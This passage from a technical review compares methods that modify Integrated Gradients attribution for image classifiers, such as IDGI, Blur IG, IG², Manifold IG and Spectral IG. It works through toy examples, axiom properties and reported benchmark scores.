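Weighting cannot remove an artefact that arises while the output is changing. In the sigmoid example, D is large in the steep band. IDG gives about (33.3, −30.0) at the input (1, 0.9) and (33.3, −26.7) at (1, 0.8). The score of x₁ no longer halves between the two inputs, but the total doubles from 3.3 to 6.7 with almost no change in output. The ratio of the two features' scores is the same as under IG.

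The experiments used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. IDG beat IG, Split IG and Guided IG on all twelve combinations of network and test. An ablation on ResNet-101 separates the effect of the weighting from that of the sampling. On the insertion test, which resembles the softmax information curve (SIC) used to evaluate Guided IG, weighting alone raised the score from 0.513 to 0.546. Placing more steps where the output rises fastest then raised it to 0.586, so the sampling contributed at least as much as the weighting on this test.

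This sampling method first evaluates the output at evenly spaced points (50 in the experiments), then distributes 50 gradient evaluations among the intervals between them. In one example, the resulting map matched one computed with 600 evenly spaced steps.

### Keeping only the gradient's direction

IDGI works on any path. At each step, it computes the gradient g at the current point and the change in output d to the next point. It then adds to feature i's score

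d × gᵢ² / ‖g‖²

Where the output is flat, d is zero and the step adds nothing. The attributions are then (0.5, 0.5) in the bump example and at both inputs in the sigmoid example, so the artefacts and the instability disappear. The jump for max(x₁, x₂) remains because the gradient itself changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

IDGI's formula does not include the distance each feature moves. For F = x₁ + x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), IDGI gives both features 0.5, even though x₂ has not changed. A black pixel can therefore receive a nonzero score with a black baseline, but so can other features that are the same in the baseline and the input.

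*IDGI* states that its method preserves completeness, the dummy axiom, implementation invariance and symmetry if the underlying method has them, but that linearity fails. This failure affects even models whose features do not interact. For F = x₁ + 2x₂ and a move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the features contribute 1 and 2, but IDGI attributes 0.6 and 2.4 to them. Sensitivity also requires the output to rise or fall steadily along the path. Otherwise, positive and negative contributions to the only relevant feature could cancel.

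IDGI satisfies completeness exactly for any number of steps, because the values of d add up to the whole change in output. The usual completeness check therefore can't be used to detect too few steps. If a long step begins on a flat stretch and ends after a steep rise, IDGI divides the entire rise among the features according to the gradient on the flat stretch.

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, re-ran IDGI on ten ImageNet networks. They applied it to IG, Guided IG and Blur IG, whose path runs from a blurred copy of the photograph to the original. For each network they used the 33,000 to 39,000 validation photographs that it classified correctly. The table gives insertion scores at 128 steps for seven of the networks.

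| Network | IG | IG + IDGI | Guided IG | Guided IG + IDGI | Blur IG | Blur IG + IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.127 | 0.374 | 0.155 | 0.299 | 0.080 | 0.281 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.135 | 0.419 | 0.160 | 0.399 | 0.102 | 0.379 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.057 | 0.207 | 0.241 | 0.237 |
| ResNet101V2 | 0.184 | 0.262 | 0.213 | 0.396 | 0.430 | 0.423 |
| ResNet152V2 | 0.197 | 0.270 | 0.223 | 0.408 | 0.140 | 0.377 |
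| VGG16 | 0.049 | 0.287 | 0.056 | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.231 |
| VGG19 | 0.058 | 0.319 | 0.069 | 0.233 | 0.256 | 0.285 |

IDGI raised the insertion score in 27 of the 30 combinations of network and method, and the three exceptions all involved Blur IG. On two other measures, IDGI lowered IG's results for ResNet152V2, in one case from 0.260 to 0.240.

Singhi and Kumari suggest that residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, may explain the exceptions. But ResNet152V2 also has them, and IDGI raised Blur IG's score on that network from 0.140 to 0.377. In all three exceptions, Blur IG already scored unusually well. Its score was also more than six times as high on VGG19 as on VGG16, a network of almost the same design. A gap that large may come from a difference between the runs rather than between the networks.

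IDGI needs about as many gradients as the method it modifies, but its results depend more on the number of steps. Increasing the steps from 8 to 128 raised the insertion score on Inception-v3 by 0.024 for IG and by 0.224 for IG with IDGI. Singhi and Kumari attribute this to the first-order approximation in each step, which is accurate only if the output changes little.

They also compared the maps for each photograph before and after JPEG compression, which is one of the few tests of these methods on nearby inputs. The table gives the negative logarithm of the mean squared difference between the two maps, so higher values mean more similar maps.

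| Method | Alone | With IDGI |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 2.619 | 8.949 |
| Guided IG | 0.845 | 8.029 |
| Blur IG | 3.466 | 8.778 |

The improvement is hard to interpret because Singhi and Kumari do not mention scaling the maps to a common magnitude. While the output rises, IDGI's contributions are never negative and sum to the rise, whereas IG's positive and negative scores can each be far larger than their sum. IDGI's scores may therefore be smaller, which would reduce the squared differences even if the ranking of the pixels were no more stable.

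Guided IG had the largest differences, and its maps looked starkly different when Singhi and Kumari computed them on a GPU and on a CPU. Rounding differences could cause this by changing the order in which pixels move, which would fit the jumps derived earlier from small examples.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad, as *Manifold Integrated Gradients* summarises it, averages the attribution maps of several noisy copies of an image. Applied to IG, it computes

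(1/n) Σₖ IG(x + εₖ)

where each εₖ is a fresh sample of random noise. The baseline stays fixed, so the lines fan out from it to different points around the input.

Averaging attributions over noisy copies of each input smooths out the jump in the attributions for max(x₁, x₂) between the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each feature, x₁ is larger than x₂ in slightly more than half the copies of the first input and slightly less than half the copies of the second. The average attributions are about (0.56, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.56), instead of (1, 0) and (0, 1) without noise.

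The same reasoning gives a limit that does not depend on how smooth the model is. If a feature's scores always lie within an interval of width W, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then its average scores at two inputs x and y differ by at most about

0.4 W ‖x − y‖ / σ

This holds because adding noise to x and y produces almost the same distribution of copies when the two inputs are much closer together than σ. The limit applies to the exact average. An average over n copies also has a random error proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error requires four times as many copies.

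Stable scores can still be inaccurate. In the sigmoid example, averaging over the same noise gives x₁ a score of about 4.75 at both (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.8), where IG alone gives 10 and 5. Averaging almost removes the instability but leaves most of the artefact, because the large scores have the same sign on every line that crosses the boundary. In the bump example, x₁'s score stays at about 5.5.

The average also describes the model less precisely. About 36% of the noisy copies of (1, 0.9) lie on the other side of the boundary, so their average output is 0.64 instead of 1, and completeness applies to that average. In the max example, the scores (0.56, 0.50) no longer show that only x₁ determines the output at (1, 0.99). Averaging hides any change in the model's behaviour over distances much smaller than σ, whether it is noise or a real switch between features.

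Averaging IG over n noisy copies of the input preserves linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, as long as the noise does not depend on the model. It requires n times as many gradients as IG, so 50 copies with 200 steps each require 10,000 gradients. There is some evidence that averaging improves stability in trained networks. In experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, averaging over noisy copies largely recovered the original maps from manipulated photographs.

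### Averaging over baselines

Another option is to keep the input fixed and average the attributions over baselines, such as images drawn from the training data. The scores then sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines.

Averaging over baselines also steadies the attributions in the max example. Suppose the baseline is (0, c), with c equally likely to take any value from −0.5 to 0.5. The average score of x₁ is about 0.54 at (1, 0.99) and 0.46 at (0.99, 1), because only a few of the lines now begin close to the crease. But every line still ends at the input, so this method helps least with steep regions close to the input. Averaging over noisy inputs helps least with steep regions close to the baseline, since every line begins there.

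Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, tested Expected IG, which draws its baselines from data. On ImageNet, its localisation AUC was 0.666, compared with 0.536 for IG with a black baseline. On CelebA photographs of faces, its AUC was slightly lower than IG's, at 0.698 compared with 0.705. These tests don't show whether the ImageNet gain came from averaging over baselines or from using real images instead of black. Testing IG with a single real image as the baseline for each photograph would have separated the two effects.

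Expected IG preserves linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. The computation it needs grows with the number of baselines if each baseline gets its own full straight-line path.

### Paths through realistic images

To avoid the unrealistic images on the straight line, several methods use a generative model, which learns to produce realistic ones.

Enhanced IG is the simplest of these in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. They implement it with a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short latent vector and a decoder network turns the vector back into an image. The path is a straight line between two latent vectors, which the decoder turns into a curved path between images. Salek and Enguehard's comparison uses a different, graph-based version, so results under this name may refer to different procedures.

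Manifold IG replaces the straight latent line with a geodesic. Let z(t) be a path of latent vectors and J the table of derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to z. The length of the path is

∫₀¹ ‖J z′(t)‖ dt

This is the ordinary length of the path that the decoder traces through image space, so the classifier does not affect it. Manifold IG divides the latent path into points, moves them to minimise a discrete version of this length, decodes them, and integrates the classifier's gradient along the decoded path.

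The authors' abstract reports a substantial increase in robustness to targeted attacks. Such an attack looks for an altered image x̃ that minimises

‖A(x̃) − A(target)‖² + c (F(x̃) − F(x))²

Dombrowski and colleagues introduced this kind of attack, and c sets how strongly it preserves the output. One possible reason for the robustness is that encoding and decoding removes part of the perturbation before the classifier receives the image. If so, the same reconstruction step might also protect ordinary IG.

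*Manifold Integrated Gradients* trains its classifier on an autoencoder's reconstructions, so it explains that classifier, not one trained on the original photographs. If the path ends at the reconstruction, completeness applies to the classifier's output on the reconstruction, not on the photograph. Two autoencoders can also give different attribution scores for the same classifier and photograph. If the autoencoder and endpoints are fixed, the path is the same for every classifier, so linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance hold. Symmetry can fail if the autoencoder treats two interchangeable pixels differently.

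Kim and colleagues compared Manifold IG and Enhanced IG with IG on three datasets and three networks, using classifiers that had not been trained on reconstructions. Their DiffID measure subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so higher is better. Manifold IG beat IG in only two of the nine combinations of dataset and network, and Enhanced IG did so in three. On ImageNet with ResNet18, the scores were 0.160 for Manifold IG, 0.150 for Enhanced IG and 0.159 for IG.

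Both methods used a black baseline in this comparison. A black image is not a realistic photograph, so the autoencoder may represent the start of the path poorly.

Denoising Diffusion Path uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. According to Kim and colleagues, the method keeps the intermediate images realistic. It requires a trained diffusion model as well as the classifier's gradients. As with Manifold IG, the choice of generative model can affect the explanation.

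### Why realistic paths can still be steep

A path through realistic images still has to cross the classifier's decision boundary if its endpoints belong to different classes. Keeping the path within realistic images also doesn't restrict the part of the gradient that points away from the path.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the bump example are equal throughout the training data, so all the data lie on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The most realistic path is then the straight line, which gives the artefact scores (5.5, −4.5). The detour through (0.6, 0.8) removes the artefact but passes through inputs that never occur in the data.

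Training may leave such gradients in place. If x₁ − x₂ is zero in all the data, changing the 5 in the formula does not affect the ordinary training loss. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* cites an argument by Srinivas and colleagues that a model's gradients look meaningful to people when the model is more robust off the data than on it. Choosing a different path cannot guarantee this robustness, because it is a property of the model.

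### The transport-geodesic method

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) choose the baseline and path together. They look for the flow that turns a simple distribution, such as random noise, into the distribution of real images with the least kinetic action. Kinetic action is the average squared speed of the moving points, added up over time.

For an input x, Zhang and colleagues follow the flow backwards to its starting point, which they use as the baseline. They then follow it forwards, adding up the classifier's gradients along the way. In the ideal case, each point moves in a straight line at constant speed, and the method reduces to IG with a baseline matched to the input, as they acknowledge. It therefore has no way to go around a steep region.

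In practice they approximate the ideal flow with a neural network. The learned paths were only 2.3% longer than straight lines on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% longer on CelebA-HQ. They also compared these paths with straight lines between the same endpoints on some of the CIFAR-10 images, and the results were similar. The straight line did slightly better on deletion and the learned path on insertion. Any advantage over ordinary IG therefore seems to come mainly from the baseline.

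That advantage was also uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.456 for the transport method and 0.670 for IG, but the reported spread was about 0.97 for both. A path based on a diffusion model scored 0.444. On CelebA-HQ, all three methods scored between 0.175 and 0.188.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed path, the usual path integral is the only rule that satisfies a set of axioms including completeness, linearity and a requirement that a feature's score depend only on that feature's contributions along the path. The theorem does not show that any path is better than another. Because the flow does not depend on the classifier, the method stays linear, but it preserves symmetry only if the flow treats interchangeable features alike.

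They also prove that if the learned flow's velocity differs from the ideal one by at most ε, each attribution differs by at most Cε. The constant C depends partly on the Lipschitz constant of the classifier's gradient, so the bound is weaker for models whose gradients change quickly. This stability guarantee covers errors in the flow, not changes to the input.

The stability experiment also compared training runs. Retraining the flow on its own pairs of endpoints raised the average rank correlation between maps produced with three random seeds from 0.66 to 0.88. The maps still vary with the seed of an auxiliary model, a problem that IG does not have. The result does not show how the maps respond to a small change in the photograph.

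The method requires training a flow and then solving its equation backwards and forwards for each input. The sum of the scores differed from the correct total by an average of 5.3% with 50 steps and 1.3% with 200.

### Blurred images as a path

Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred version of the input and gradually sharpens it. At blur level α, the pixel at position (p, q) has the value

Σₘ,ₙ (1/πα) exp(−(m² + n²)/α) x(p − m, q − n)

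which is a weighted average of the pixels around it. The method integrates the gradient as α falls towards zero. It needs no separate baseline, and a black object can receive a score because blurring brightens it when its surroundings are lighter.

On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues measured DiffID scores of 0.312 for ResNet18, 0.326 for VGG16 and 0.347 for Inception-v3, compared with 0.159, 0.240 and 0.192 for IG. This gain is much larger than either autoencoder method achieved, and it requires no auxiliary model. But in their example photographs, attribution increased mostly along high-contrast edges. These edges change most as the image sharpens, so the map partly reflects the blur.

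Blur IG satisfies completeness relative to its blurred starting image, along with linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. It needs about as many gradients as IG, but evenly spaced blur levels can waste gradients on steps that barely change the image. In one example from Singhi and Kumari, most of the sharpening occurred in the last 10% of the steps.

### A path towards another class

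IG² starts at the input and moves towards a reference image from another class. Let R be the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer. At each step, the method computes the gradient of the distance

‖R(x + δ) − R(reference)‖

with respect to the change δ, scales it to a fixed length and moves δ in the opposite direction. The endpoint becomes the baseline. IG² then integrates the gradient of the original class's output back along this path. Unlike Guided IG, it deliberately moves in directions that change the classifier's representation quickly.

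In the sigmoid example, with the output itself as R, both paths cross the boundary at a right angle. The scores are about (0.5, 0.5) at both (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.8). Both are positive because the baseline has a lower x₁ and a higher x₂ than the input. The large scores disappear because the method attributes the change in output from this baseline, whereas IG in the earlier case attributes the change from (0, 0).

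Zhuo and Ge report a localisation AUC of 0.805 for IG² on ImageNet, compared with 0.599 for Guided IG and 0.666 for Expected IG. In a test that removes important pixels (lower is better), IG scored 0.205, Expected IG 0.116 and IG² 0.115, so using real baselines alone gave most of IG²'s improvement over IG.

Kim and colleagues, who used random references, found less consistent results. IG² beat IG on ImageNet for all three networks, but on flower photographs its DiffID score with ResNet18 was 0.019, compared with 0.177 for IG. The choice of reference may explain some of the difference.

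Zhuo and Ge prove that their method satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom, implementation invariance and symmetry. Because the path uses an internal layer, their proof of implementation invariance assumes that the two networks being compared agree in that layer as well as in their outputs. The method does not satisfy linearity in general, because adding two models can change the path. Each step requires one gradient for the path and another for the score, and the path's gradients must be computed in sequence.

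Zhuo and Ge also note that their search uses the same procedure as an adversarial attack. They argue that its endpoint stays close to real images, but the distance formula does not require this.

### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Spectral IG introduces large patterns before fine detail. For each colour channel, it treats the difference between input and baseline as a table of numbers and applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns:

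Δ = Σⱼ σⱼ uⱼ vⱼᵀ

Each pattern uⱼvⱼᵀ is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, and σⱼ is its strength. The strongest patterns usually contain large shapes and the weakest contain texture and noise. Pattern j enters at a constant rate between

start = (1 − ω)(1 − σⱼ/σ₁) and end = start + ω

where σ₁ is the greatest strength. With the recommended ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern enters over the first 40% of the path, and one half as strong enters between 30% and 70%. Setting ω to 1 gives ordinary IG.

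Spectral IG had the best DiffID score in seven of the nine combinations that Kim and colleagues tested. On ImageNet it scored 0.342 for ResNet18, 0.374 for VGG16 and 0.378 for Inception-v3, modestly better than Blur IG. It needs no auxiliary model and took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for IG.

The path depends on the image but not on the classifier, so the method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, but it does not satisfy symmetry in the original sense. Kim and colleagues prove that the attribution map rotates or flips with the image if the rotation or flip leaves the classifier's output unchanged, but this result covers only rearrangements of the whole image.

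In one example, the baseline is black and the image has four pixels, with values 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The output is the product of the two top pixels, so symmetry requires each of them to score 0.5. Adding the first pattern brings the top pixels to about 1.17 and 0.72. If the second pattern is added only after that, their final scores are about 0.28 and 0.72. Pixels can also reverse direction on this path: the bottom-right pixel, which is black in both the baseline and the image, rises to 0.45 and returns to zero.

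An input that is a single row of numbers, as in ordinary tabular data, has only one pattern, so Spectral IG is identical to IG and leaves every two-feature artefact in the earlier examples unchanged. Kim and colleagues also tried the method on text, where they found the ordering by strength less useful.

### How the repairs compare

Most of these methods are designed to produce cleaner maps for individual images. The last column of the table shows whether there is evidence on how their scores change between nearby inputs.

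| Method | What it changes | Main target | Stability measured for nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Decision Gradients | Weight of each point on the line | Spurious scores | None found |
| IDGI | How each step divides the change in output | Spurious scores | Yes, under JPEG compression, but apparently without scaling the maps |
| SmoothGrad with IG | Averages over noisy inputs | Both | Some evidence from manipulated photographs |
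| Expected IG | Averages over baselines | Baseline effects and spurious scores | None found |
| Enhanced IG | Path, using an autoencoder or data graph | Spurious scores | None found |
| Manifold IG | Path, using an autoencoder's geodesics | Both | Yes, under targeted attacks |
| Denoising Diffusion Path | Path, using a diffusion model | Spurious scores | None found |
| Transport-geodesic method | Baseline and path, using a learned flow | Arbitrary choice of path | Only across training runs of the flow |
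| Blur IG | Baseline and path, using blur | Spurious scores | Yes, under JPEG compression, but apparently without scaling the maps |
| IG² | Baseline and path, using the classifier | Baseline effects and spurious scores | None found |
| Spectral IG | Path, using SVD | Spurious scores | None found |
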